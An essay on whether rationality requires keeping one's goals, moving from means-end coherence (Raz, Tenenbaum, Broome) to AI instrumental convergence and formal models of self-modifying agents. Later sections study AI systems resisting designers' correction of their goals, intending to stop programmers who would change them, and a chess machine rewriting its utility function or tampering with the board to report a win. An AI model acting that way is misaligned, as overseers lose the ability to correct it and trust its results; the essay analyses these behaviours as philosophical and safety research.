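Many philosophers also accept a requirement not to abandon intentions arbitrarily, which wouldn't follow from the requirement to take the means to one's ends. If there is one, Marian might violate it by dropping the race on a whim, even though doing so makes her means-end coherent.

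### Do ends and means need a rule of their own?

Raz doubts that it is always irrational to have an end without intending the means to it. He describes someone who intends to retire to the seaside in twenty years, makes no plans for it and gives up the idea after ten. This person was never irrational. Means-end coherence can allow for that, since he didn't yet need to intend any particular means. A harder case is Raz's example of a smoker who wants to quit and believes that the only way is to stop completely at once, but is still working up the nerve. Raz thinks the smoker isn't irrational yet. A defender of the requirement would have to count this as a reasonable delay, or say that the smoker has the aim of quitting but doesn't yet intend to.

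When people irrationally neglect the means to their ends, Raz blames more general faults, such as weakness of will and dithering, which can also stop someone from adopting an end she should adopt. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, replies that a fault that is more widespread than expected is still a fault of a particular kind. We could conclude that instrumental irrationality is broader than we thought, rather than that it doesn't exist.

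Raz also denies that adopting an end gives anyone a reason to pursue it. If Marian has a reason to register, it comes from whatever makes the race worth swimming, perhaps the money it raises for a hospital. The hospital is just as worth supporting after she gives up the race, so on Raz's view she may still have a reason to swim.

Sergio Tenenbaum keeps a rule about means but starts from actions instead of intentions. In his theory, an agent's ends are the things she is already intentionally doing. The blog post *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of baking a cake, which leaves gaps for other things, such as checking on the cat. As Brunero explains the theory, an agent is irrational if she pursues an end without taking any means that she knows to be enough to achieve it. When she realises that she can't achieve all her ends together, she has to abandon at least one of the conflicting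 ends. Someone who wants to swim in a race and watch a football match at the same hour must give up one of them, but the theory doesn't determine which.

Marian's race is a problem for Tenenbaum's theory because she has decided to swim but hasn't acted on the decision, so it isn't clear that she is pursuing an end yet. Tenenbaum can treat her decision as the beginning of a long action that starts with a gap. Brunero replies that if she never does anything further, there is no action for the gap to be part of, but she is still irrational. He suggests letting intentions for the future count as well as actions.

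His other objection concerns Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies a committee instead, without knowing whether that will be enough. She is passing up the only sufficient means she knows of, yet she seems perfectly rational. Tenenbaum's theory can deal with such cases if the agent revises her end, so that Patty is now only *trying* to get a logician, and lobbying is sufficient for that end.

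This amounts to replacing a goal that may fail with one that Patty can be sure of achieving. If the dean turns her down, she will have achieved her goal of trying to hire a logician, but she still won't have one. Brunero thinks she would rightly say that she wanted to hire a logician all along.

Brunero also thinks the revision excuses too much. Suppose Patty could get her logician just by collecting paperwork from the mathematics building, but she has a phobia of the building and refuses to go in. If unwillingness to take the means were enough for her to change her end to trying to get a logician, she would be as rational here as when she refuses to blackmail anyone. He thinks she isn't, because here she has no good reason to refuse. We can only tell the two cases apart by judging her reasons, and a rule about fitting means to ends doesn't cover those.

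### Whether an end is worth keeping

Means-end coherence has the same limit. We can see that Marian is incoherent without knowing anything about the race. Two friends who disagree about whether she should swim can agree that she shouldn't intend to swim while believing she must register and not intending to. For the same reason, the requirement can't settle their disagreement or help Marian choose between registering and giving up the swim. That choice is a matter for ends-rationality, which concerns whether she has good reasons for the ends she chooses.

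On Monday night, Marian's wall is half painted. She is incoherent if she still intends it to be blue by Tuesday night, believes this will happen only if she now intends to paint tomorrow, and doesn't intend to paint then. If she stops intending the wall to be blue, she is coherent again, whether she had a good reason, a bad one or none. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* relies on this feature of means-rationality to argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

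## Is there any moment at which giving up a goal is irrational?

Marian can always make herself coherent by no longer intending the wall to be blue. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler build on this to argue against the well-known prediction that almost any intelligent machine will try to keep its goals. They think an agent can abandon a goal, even on a whim, without ever neglecting the means to a goal it has at the time.

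### Why a machine might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to protect their utility functions from change.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future and so keeps working on them. He applies this only to final goals, since a sensible agent will often drop a subgoal when it learns of a better route. He thinks keeping the same goals may matter more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided that another copy with the same goals carries on.

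Bostrom's claim that a machine will keep its goal is one case of his instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them even if we know nothing about their final goals. He also holds the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He therefore can't argue that a machine will keep its goal because the goal is a good one, and has to rely on means-rationality alone.

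*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a stronger version of the argument, for a machine whose only goal is to maximise a utility function. If the machine can foresee that an action will alter the function, it will never choose that action, because it would then stop maximising the original one. "Never" is too strong, as Häggström's captive paperclip machine showed. Bostrom himself makes exceptions for social pressures and for agents that want to have different goals. He also says an agent may delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision.

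In all these exceptions the agent gets something out of the change. Southan and his co-authors defend an agent that gets nothing.

### The argument

Suppose Marian paints all day on Monday, stops wanting the wall to be blue at midnight, and doesn't paint on Tuesday. The argument can then go as follows.

1. An agent is means-irrational only if, at some time, she fails to take a required means to a goal she has at that time.
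2. Until midnight, Marian has the goal and takes the means it requires.
3. After midnight, a blue wall is no longer her goal, so means-rationality doesn't require her to take the means to it.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.
5. So she isn't means-irrational.

The "timing problem" is that defenders of goal preservation can't find a time at which an agent who gives up a goal acts irrationally. Southan has since said that the name is left over from an earlier version of the argument and that timing isn't the real issue.

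The paper concludes only that means-rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal. In a forum discussion of the paper in 2025, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is usually rational. There may also be other reasons to keep a goal. Someone who believes that killing is wrong may refuse to become a person who wants to kill, and someone whose life would go worse without a goal may keep it for her own sake. But Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover agents with no moral beliefs and no well-being, so it can't rely on these reasons. Building a machine that couldn't change its goal wouldn't support the thesis either, because rationality wouldn't be the reason the machine kept its goal.

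Southan also said that the argument doesn't predict what any agent will do. This seems to conflict with the paper's abstract, which rejects the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals. An agent may tend to do something that rationality doesn't require. For example, most people who intend to swim in a race register for it, though they could also satisfy means-end coherence by giving up the intention to swim.

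In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to look for such tendencies and found that even if we pick an agent's intrinsic desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve its desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of machines, stresses that Gallow found only biases, not guarantees. But a claim about what agents tend to do requires only a bias. If the timing argument succeeds, Bostrom can't count every agent that drops a goal as means-irrational, but he could still be right about what most agents will do.

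### Ronya's cake

The forum discussion focused on another example. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to give it up. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines.

One critic argued that Ronya should keep her goal on Monday because she would then have fewer failures. If she keeps it, she will eat the cake and have no failures. If she abandons it, she will decline the cake and have one. Southan replied that she would have no failures in the second case either. Declining the cake on Tuesday would fail to meet the goal she abandoned, but this wouldn't count as failing to meet her own goal because she would no longer have it.

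On Tuesday, Ronya has no preference about cake. Her behaviour doesn't match the goal "eat cake when someone offers it", but neither does the behaviour of a colleague who never liked cake, and nobody would call that a failure on the colleague's part. Southan doesn't claim that Ronya gains anything, either.

The critic counts the cakes Ronya declines, while Southan counts the occasions on which she goes against a goal she has. Both counts are correct, but the critic's seems to be the one that should matter to her on Monday. She wants to eat cake that day, and she may not care at all about never having failed by her own goals.

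Southan conceded that cake isn't the best example and referred the critic to the paper's replies to two objections, the "delay objection" and the "goal-first objection". Putting the goal first would mean looking at what the goal is about, here the cake, before asking whose goal it is at the time. Southan's answer in the discussion was that Ronya can use her current goal to look ahead and still treat Tuesday's failure as irrelevant, because she can see that she won't have the goal then. That would make sense if all she wanted on Monday was to eat cake for as long as she went on wanting to. Many goals don't come with that condition. (Other critics said that the argument fits only a short-sighted agent, which Southan denied.)

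### The goal-preserve button

According to the delay objection, the agent goes wrong before she loses the goal, by failing to make sure she keeps it. A critic of the paper put this most clearly, using a simplified version of the wall example. Marian knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on Monday, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish, but she doesn't press it.

The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still has the goal, and she knows that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps the goal. Keeping it is therefore a necessary means. Although Marian paints diligently all Monday, she neglects this means, so the critic denies step 2 of the numbered argument.

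Southan and his co-authors anticipated this. They accept that an agent usually violates means-rationality by arranging now to lack what she will need later. Marian would be irrational if she sold her only ladder on Monday night while planning to paint the top of the wall on Tuesday. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. In that case, the wall stays unfinished because she gave up the goal, and she can fail to finish it only after the goal is gone. So she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it.

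The critic replied that failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes someone means-irrational. What makes her irrational is neglecting a necessary means.

### Does irrationality need a failure?

The critic seems to be right about this, because people often fail without being irrational or succeed despite being irrational. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and wrongly believes that a bottle contains gin. If she intends to mix its contents with tonic and drink the mixture, she won't get a gin and tonic. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such a case, we might still say that she has achieved a kind of rational coherence. Now suppose someone intends to catch a train, believes she can't board without a ticket and doesn't intend to buy one. If the guard happens to let everyone on free that day, she will catch her train even though she was incoherent.

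The standard requirement doesn't mention failure either. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* quotes John Broome's version, which concerns only what the agent intends and believes at a single time, *t*.

Let *t* be six o'clock on Monday evening, the end a blue wall, and the means keeping the goal overnight. At *t*, Marian intends the wall to be blue. She believes that the wall won't be blue if she loses the goal, and that she will lose the goal unless she intends to keep it. So she must intend to keep it, but she doesn't. This conclusion doesn't depend on what she wants on Tuesday, or on whether Tuesday comes at all.

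A standard based on failure would also excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house. She believes that this will happen only if she writes a will, but she decides not to write one. She is dead when the house goes to someone else, so unless the dead have goals, she never fails to achieve a goal while she has it. But surely she was irrational while she was alive.

Or suppose that on Monday Marian wants the wall blue, and knows she will lose interest overnight and can't prevent it. She could post an order that day to a painter who would finish the job whatever she said on Tuesday, but she doesn't. She has neglected an ordinary means to her goal, though she will no longer have that goal by the time the painter would have finished.

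Southan and his co-authors can say that their exception covers neither case, since neither agent neglects to keep her goal. But their reason for the exception, that the agent doesn't have the goal at the moment of failure, applies to both. They would need a different reason for treating the loss of a goal as special.

One possible argument is that means-rationality leaves the choice of ends to ends-rationality, so it would interfere with that choice if it required Marian to keep an end. It might then seem natural to say that an end is never a means to itself.

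But the button objection doesn't depend on any such requirement. On the wide-scope reading, coherence requires only that she not keep the goal while refusing to protect it, so she is still free to give it up.

### Dropping the goal on the spot

Marian can therefore avoid the objection by giving up the wall sooner. The table shows four things she might do at six o'clock on Monday if the goal will otherwise disappear at midnight.

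| What Marian does at six o'clock | Is she means-end incoherent? |
|---|---|
| Keeps the goal and decides to press the button | No |
| Keeps the goal and decides not to press the button | Yes, until midnight |
| Drops the goal and ignores the button | No |
| Keeps the goal, not knowing that it is at risk | No |

Only the second Marian is incoherent, and only until her goal ends. The third Marian ends up with the same half-painted wall without violating any rational requirement. So the button example shows that letting a goal lapse can be means-irrational, but not that dropping one can be.

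Another critic in the forum discussion tried to close this gap by arguing that every action starts before it happens, so an agent who deliberately abandons a goal must begin to do so while she still has it. This is doubtful for intentions. When Marian decides not to finish the wall, her decision is the same event as her ceasing to intend to finish it, so neither comes first. Preferences are harder to give up. She might need to take a pill or spend months persuading herself, and a machine would have to run whatever program rewrites its goal. If the machine still intends to achieve the old goal when it starts the program, and believes that the rewrite will prevent this, it is incoherent until the rewrite finishes. It could avoid this by dropping the intention before it starts the program.

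The difference matters for Bostrom's prediction. A machine that learns that its programmers will change its goal tomorrow, and that only it can stop them, is in the same position as Marian with her button. As long as it intends to achieve its present goal and believes that it must stop them to do so, coherence requires it to intend to stop them. It could otherwise comply only by changing its beliefs or by giving up the goal today instead of losing it tomorrow.

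Means-end coherence seldom requires an agent to protect its goals. Most goals last without any help, so an agent needn't intend to keep them. Keeping a goal may also be unnecessary for achieving it, as when an agent wants a wall built and someone else will finish it. And where keeping a goal only improves the agent's chances of achieving it, means-end coherence doesn't require the agent to keep it, though an agent that maximises expected utility would still take the improvement into account.

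### Goals without desire

The third Marian may seem implausible, because she wants a blue wall at six o'clock and a moment later, for no reason, she doesn't. One critic thought the whole argument depends on a peculiar kind of goal, which an agent can have without desiring anything, and compared such a goal to an employee's insincere promise to finish a report.

The critic's fuller point was that if an agent desires something, some mechanism in the agent leads it to make the decisions it expects to bring that thing about. Deciding to abandon the goal would have the opposite effect, so the mechanism would prevent that decision. If Marian's desire for a blue wall controls what she decides, she won't decide to get rid of the desire.

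This objection to the argument changes the subject from what is irrational to what will happen. Even if no agent ever drops a goal deliberately and for nothing, it wouldn't follow that an agent who did so would be means-irrational. But Bostrom is interested in what machines will do, and he says he focuses on intelligence because it is more useful for prediction than richer ideas of rationality. For his purposes, it would be enough if desires worked as the critic describes.

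Another participant compared the goals we should worry about to Gandhi's desire to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a change that made him willing to kill, because he cares about people not dying and can foresee what he would do afterwards. Southan agreed that some agents have goals like this, but thought that a machine without feelings might have final goals it doesn't care about the way Gandhi cares about his.

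Southan also doubted that agents are required to protect even their deeply held goals. Imagine Ally, an altruist who treats everyone's interests exactly as her own, and Egon, an egoist who wants only to satisfy his own. If someone said that both should protect their final goals, Southan would want to know why, and expected to disagree with the explanation.

The other participant then gave a different reason to expect machines to protect their goals. Humans tend to do so, current AI systems seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan found this plausible. But this argument is about the machines people are likely to build, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a claim that would hold even for a superintelligence quite unlike anything we know.

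### Can someone be irrational without a moment of irrationality?

If Marian drops the goal on the spot, she is not means-end incoherent at any moment. To conclude that she isn't irrational at all, we have to assume that irrationality always happens at a moment. This assumption is step 1 of the argument, and philosophers disagree about it.

Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* defends something close to this view. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book on the subject, divides the view into two claims, Synchronicity and Impartiality. Synchronicity is the claim that all requirements of rationality concern how an agent is at a single time. Impartiality is the claim that an agent's own past and future attitudes have no special role in settling what is rational for her now. For Hedden, when we judge rationality, the relation between Marian on Monday and Marian on Tuesday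 is much like the relation between two people. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

Hedden's reasons include puzzle cases about personal identity, in which it is unclear whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. He thinks we shouldn't have to solve such puzzles to find out what is rational to believe or do. Dizikes (2026), in *Using reason, again and again*, summarises the view as saying that only the present matters when we use reason.

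This helps Southan and his co-authors with the Marian who drops her goal on the spot. If Tuesday's Marian is like another person, she no more has to carry on with Monday's project than a new tenant has to finish painting the previous tenant's wall. But it doesn't help with the button, because there the critic finds fault with Marian at a single time, Monday evening, which Synchronicity allows. Impartiality even strengthens the objection. Suppose Monday's Marian wanted the wall blue and had hired someone else to do the second day's work, and the painter would lose interest unless Marian pressed a button. If she didn't press it, she would plainly be neglecting a means to her goal. On Hedden's view, it shouldn't make much difference that in the original case the painter is Marian herself.

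Other philosophers think that rationality does make demands across time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a bachelor's degree, which requires choosing a subject and completing its courses, and so seems to need a stable commitment. A student might drop her subject every spring, along with any wish to have studied it, and sincerely take up another. She might be coherent at every moment and still have no degree after ten years. Something seems to have gone wrong, though it may only be that she would have been better off with a degree.

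Michael Bratman argues that we make plans because we can't work everything out at the last minute, and that plans are useful only if we don't keep reconsidering them. There is therefore, on his view, rational pressure to keep an intention unless we have reason to reconsider it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for a more modest demand across time, that people fill in the details of their partial plans. Marian would violate this demand if she planned to paint on Tuesday and never decided when to start, but not if she dropped the plan.

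Podgorski (2016) defends rational demands that apply across time by pointing to mental processes, such as reasoning, that can't happen in an instant. *Rational Delay* adds that people always need some time to respond to new reasons, so we should judge how they deliberate instead of the attitudes they have at each moment. We can then criticise the Marian who drops her goal instantly, if she does so without thinking.

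Hedden replied in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing. He allowed that there might be requirements on processes, but only if they derive from more basic requirements on single moments. If he is right, the way Marian gives up her goal can't be irrational unless one of those basic requirements explains why.

Sergio Tenenbaum rejects step 1 more directly. According to *Rational Powers in Action III*, whether someone is rational over a stretch of time doesn't depend only on whether she is rational at each moment in it. Suppose the baker in his cake example keeps pausing to listen to music. One more minute of music never makes the difference between having a cake and not having one, so there is no last moment when she must go back to the kitchen. She can keep listening until it is clearly too late. Tenenbaum thinks she has then been irrational over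 the afternoon, though not at any particular moment. Andreou (2023) treats this as one of three central ideas in Tenenbaum's theory and thinks it needs further exploration.

If Tenenbaum is right, Southan and his co-authors can't rule out irrationality just by checking every moment. But Tenenbaum's baker still wants the cake when it is too late, while Marian no longer wants the wall. To find her irrational, we would need a requirement that covers the whole two days and that she can't meet by changing her mind. Bratman's pressure to keep one's intentions might be such a requirement, at least if she changed her mind for no reason.

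It isn't clear that Bostrom could use Bratman's norm. The norm requires stability, and someone can lack stability while being very good at finding means to whatever she wants at the time. But Bostrom counts planning as part of intelligence, and an agent that kept dropping its plans for no reason would be a poor planner. Even then, the norm would protect a final goal only in the way it protects any other intention, and the agent could give up the goal as soon as it had a reason to reconsider.

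## Should the choice be judged by present preferences or by later ones?

When Marian reconsiders her goal on Monday night, she could go by the preferences she has then or by the ones she will have on Tuesday. Giving up while she could still finish is a mistake by Monday's ranking. If she gives up, she will rank all three walls equally on Tuesday, and by that ranking giving up was not a mistake. She can't wait to see what Tuesday's preferences are, because they depend on what she decides on Monday.

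The same problem comes up in designing a machine that could rewrite its own goals. The designers have to specify how the machine scores a future in which its goals are different, and whether it rewrites them will depend on the scoring.

### An agent that can choose its next goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice formally. At each time step, the agent acts and then observes something. It has beliefs about which observations will follow which actions, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. Its utility function gives each possible history a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds up its utilities over all future steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

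In this model, each action has two parts. One part, such as painting or not painting, affects the world. The other sets the utility function the agent will have at the next step. If *u*<sub>t</sub> is its function at step *t*, the agent can keep its goal by choosing *u*<sub>t+1</sub> = *u*<sub>t</sub>.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents that value their actions differently. In the formulas below, *h*<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened in the world by the end of step *t*. E<sub>now</sub> is the expected value if the agent predicts its future actions from its present policy. E<sub>real</sub> is the expected value if it predicts them from the policies it will have after any changes to itself.

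| Agent | What it maximises at step *t* |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E<sub>now</sub>[*u*<sub>t+1</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) + γ*u*<sub>t+2</sub>(*h*<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ²*u*<sub>t+3</sub>(*h*<sub>t+2</sub>) + …] |
| Ignorant | E<sub>now</sub>[*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) + γ*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ²*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+2</sub>) + …] |
| Realistic | E<sub>real</sub>[*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) + γ*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ²*u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t+2</sub>) + …] |

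The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function but doesn't realise that a new function would change how it behaves. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees the change in its behaviour.

Suppose Marian can rewrite her utility function on Monday night, and only Tuesday's result counts. Her present function gives 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other. If she keeps it, she will paint on Tuesday and have an 80% chance of finishing. She could instead adopt a function that gives 1 to every outcome. She would then have no reason to paint, so we assume she wouldn't and the wall would have no chance of being blue.

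| Marian is | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant Marian expects to paint on Tuesday whichever function she has, so she sees an 80% chance of a blue wall either way. She might switch carelessly and end up with 0, as measured by the function she used to decide.

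### What the agents will do

Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that a hedonistic agent can't do better than to give itself a utility function that is always 1. No utility function can give more than 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent that adopts the constant function and keeps it gets 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum whatever it does in the world.

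Foresight wouldn't help, because the theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own later behaviour. If Marian were such an agent, she would know the wall would stay half painted, but she would use Tuesday's function to score it as a 1.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a machine that plays chess through a text interface and tries to maximise its reward. It finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, enters one that always returns 1, and no longer needs to play well. They think the machine might then not mind being shut down, but in the worst case it would care only about surviving in this state and would be hard to stop.

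By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent starts with the best possible policy by its first utility function, *u*<sub>1</sub>, then every action it later takes will be as good by *u*<sub>1</sub> as the one its original policy would have chosen, however it has changed itself in the meantime.

The proof goes one step at a time. The first action is as good as possible by assumption. Suppose every action up to some step has been as good as possible, and the agent is considering a change that would make it respond badly, as judged by *u*<sub>1</sub>, to some observation. In the model every observation has some chance of occurring, so the bad response lowers the expected value of making the change. Staying as it is would be better after that observation and at least as good after any other. The agent therefore won't make the change, and its next action will also be as good as possible. The same reasoning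 applies to each later step.

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He assumed that an agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement, since otherwise the change isn't worth the effort. Any strictly better successor would have to choose better than the original agent at some later point, but the original already makes the best choice at every point, so it never changes itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that on Hibbard's assumption even an ignorant agent would leave itself alone, because it sees nothing to gain. Their own theorem doesn't need the assumption. A realistic agent won't make a change that is worse as judged by *u*<sub>1</sub>, however it breaks ties.

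A realistic agent may still change itself in ways that don't hinder its original goal. A machine could rewrite itself to run faster. Marian could even replace her goal with pleasing her landlord, if the landlord was going to insist on a blue wall and she would paint it just as well. Theorem 16 shows that a realistic agent will go on doing what serves its original goal, which doesn't always require keeping it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The chess machine might leave its utility function alone and alter the program that runs the board to make that program report a win.

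Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This leaves out cases such as Häggström's, in which a captor reads the machine's goal directly.

The realistic agent also has to know which of its actions will change its utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world. An agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might therefore change it by mistake.

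These theorems don't show which kind of agent Marian ought to be, because each of the three does the best it can by its own way of scoring. Everitt and colleagues favour the realistic agent because they measure performance by *u*<sub>1</sub>, which they take to capture what the designers want. They acknowledge that this makes the realistic agent's good performance almost a tautology.

They also mention some drawbacks of judging by present preferences. If the designers made a mistake in *u*<sub>1</sub>, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn better values by revising its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Marian would have a similar problem if she suspected that living with a blue wall for a day would put her off blue. If she judged by Monday's preference for blue, she might do well not to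 find out. But perhaps on Monday she wants a wall in whatever colour she will turn out to like. In that case, if she went off blue, she would only be learning how to get what she already wants.

### Is an agent that wants nothing fully satisfied?

The hedonistic Marian's new function gives her the highest possible score whatever happens to the wall. That doesn't make her perfectly satisfied, because she no longer prefers any outcome to any other and so has no preference for the world to satisfy.

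A function that is always 0 would describe Marian as well as one that is always 1. Both rank all outcomes equally, so an agent with either function would always be indifferent between its options. If we call the 1 "maximally satisfied", we would have to call the 0 "maximally frustrated", though Marian is the same in both cases. The number reflects only how we chose to write down her lack of preferences.

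The hedonistic Marian's choice depends on the number we use to represent wanting nothing. If the function she is offered is always 0, she compares 0 with 0.8 and keeps her goal. If it is always 0.8, she is indifferent. If it is always some number above 0.8, she gives up her goal.

Theorem 14 is still correct, and it may describe some machines accurately. A program might actually store a number and act to increase it, and for that program the difference between 1 and 0 is real. Everitt and colleagues' warning about the chess machine doesn't depend on whether the machine is satisfied. But we can't use their theorem to argue that abandoning a goal satisfies an agent's preferences.

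Replacing a goal, by contrast, can leave an agent with a satisfied preference. Marian would have one if she adopted a function that gives 1 to a half-painted wall and 0 to every other outcome, and then put down her brush. The hedonistic agent gives this change a score of 1, the same as it gives the change to a constant function. To tell which change leaves her with a satisfied preference, we have to check whether her new function ranks any outcome above another.

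### Comparing Monday's utilities with Tuesday's

Even when the new function isn't constant, the hedonistic agent's comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose Marian could replace her goal of a blue wall with the goal of a white gate, and would then have a 90% chance of getting one. If the new function gives 1 to a white gate and 0 to any other, her expected utility from switching is 0.9. That is more than the 0.8 she expects from keeping her old goal, so she switches. If the function gives a white gate 0.5 instead, her expected utility from switching is only 0.45, so she keeps her old goal.

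Both versions of the new function describe the same preferences, so Marian would make the same choices about gates with either. Requiring utilities to lie between 0 and 1, as Everitt and colleagues do, doesn't help, because both versions meet that requirement.

The realistic agent avoids the problem by scoring both options with one function. Suppose we rescale Marian's present function so that a blue wall gets 5 and any other wall gets 1. Keeping the goal is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 and switching to the constant function is worth 1, so she still keeps the goal. As Gallow notes in a proof, rescaling a single function in this way never changes which act has the highest expected utility. But the hedonistic agent uses two functions, and rescaling only one of them can change which option scores higher.

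To compare utilities across a change of preferences, we therefore need a further assumption about how the two scales relate. We might give every utility function a 1 for its best outcome and a 0 for its worst. Marian should then switch to the gate. But this gives a passing fancy for a white gate as much weight as something she has wanted for years. It also fails for an agent that wants nothing, because the rescaled utility of an outcome is (*u* − worst)/(best − worst), and the denominator is zero when the best and worst outcomes have the same utility.

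Another option is to compare how strongly Marian feels about the wall on Monday with how strongly she would feel about the gate on Tuesday. But people can have preferences without strong feelings, and a machine might have no feelings at all. Or we could ask her on Monday whether she would rather want a blue wall and have one, or want a white gate and have one. She may well have an answer, which would put both outcomes on one scale. But her answer would depend on the preferences she has on Monday, so we would still be judging by her present preferences.

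We can use present preferences without any such assumption, which counts in their favour. They needn't be short-sighted or selfish, either. On Monday, Marian may want her Tuesday self to get whatever she wants then, and a realistic agent can take this into account. Someone might still think that later preferences matter in their own right, perhaps because they affect how well a life goes. Anyone who holds this view would have to say how to compare later preferences with present ones, but that doesn't show the view is wrong.

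### Does the timing argument need a short-sighted agent?

According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that abandons a goal never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time. Several critics objected that this holds only for an agent that considers only its next step.

One of them was the commenter whose machine can switch its goal from paperclips to cakes. Suppose it can make ten paperclips now in either of two ways, one of which also switches its goal. If it cares only about the paperclips it makes now, it scores both ways at 10 and may pick either. If it cares about its total and could make ten more in the next step, it scores keeping its goal at 20 and changing it at 10, because after the change it would bake cakes instead.

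Looking two steps ahead is therefore enough to give the machine a reason to keep its goal, though there are exceptions. If it has run out of wire and can't get any more, it loses nothing by changing. The critic also described a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If this machine plans only two steps ahead, and killing people wouldn't help it make paperclips in the next step, it can safely drop the part about killing, since it will behave the same way. A machine that planned further ahead would have to consider whether killing might become useful later.

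Southan answered that it doesn't matter how far ahead the agent looks, because the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function. On this view Marian, like Ronya with her cake, can foresee the failure on Monday and still treat it as irrelevant.

Southan seems right that the argument doesn't need a short-sighted agent. But a far-sighted Marian has to score what she foresees. If she uses Monday's function, the half-painted wall gets 0, which counts heavily against giving up the goal. The critic concluded that she must either ignore the future or judge it by something other than her current goal. If she does the latter, the critic thought, she should want a goal that is always satisfied, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan denied making either assumption and said the argument wasn't about what satisfies an agent most.

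The argument seems to need an agent that correctly foresees losing its goal and doesn't mind. None of the three agents is like this in general. The ignorant agent doesn't mind losing its goal, but only because it is wrong about what it will do afterwards. Another critic knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as irrational. Marian can be means-end coherent just by dropping her goal on the spot, but a realistic agent meets a stricter standard. It has to choose the option with the highest expected utility according to its present utility function, and changing that function is one of its options. By this standard, Marian makes her mistake on Monday night, when she picks an option worth 0 over one worth 0.8.

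But this verdict depends on a delay in Everitt and colleagues' model. A new utility function takes effect only at the next step, so the agent always has its old function while it decides whether to replace it. This assumption fits a person who can drop a goal immediately less well than it fits a machine that has to run a program to rewrite its goals.

### What an agent with random desires would choose

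Bostrom's prediction was about what intelligent agents will tend to do, whatever they happen to want. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility by her present desires. A number D(W) measures how well each possible world W would satisfy those desires. Since we don't know what Sia wants, Gallow treats these numbers as random and makes three main assumptions about them:

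- On average, we expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ.
- For any given amount, a world is as likely to exceed μ by at least that much as to fall short of it by at least that much.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

So if Sia makes a single choice between two acts, we should think she is equally likely to prefer either. The bias towards keeping her desires appears when she has another choice to make afterwards. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, A and B, but can first change her desires so that she will prefer A.

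If Sia cares only about the prizes, she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she already prefers A, so making herself prefer A would make no difference. The other half of the time she prefers B, and the change would make her pick the prize she currently wants less.

Sia might also care about whether her desires change. If she keeps them, she will get whichever prize she likes better, so she will change them only if she would rather change them and get A than keep them and get either prize. Gallow argues that the chance of this is less than 50%. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes also come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires with a probability of 2/3. With nine prizes instead of two, the probability that she keeps them would be 9/10.

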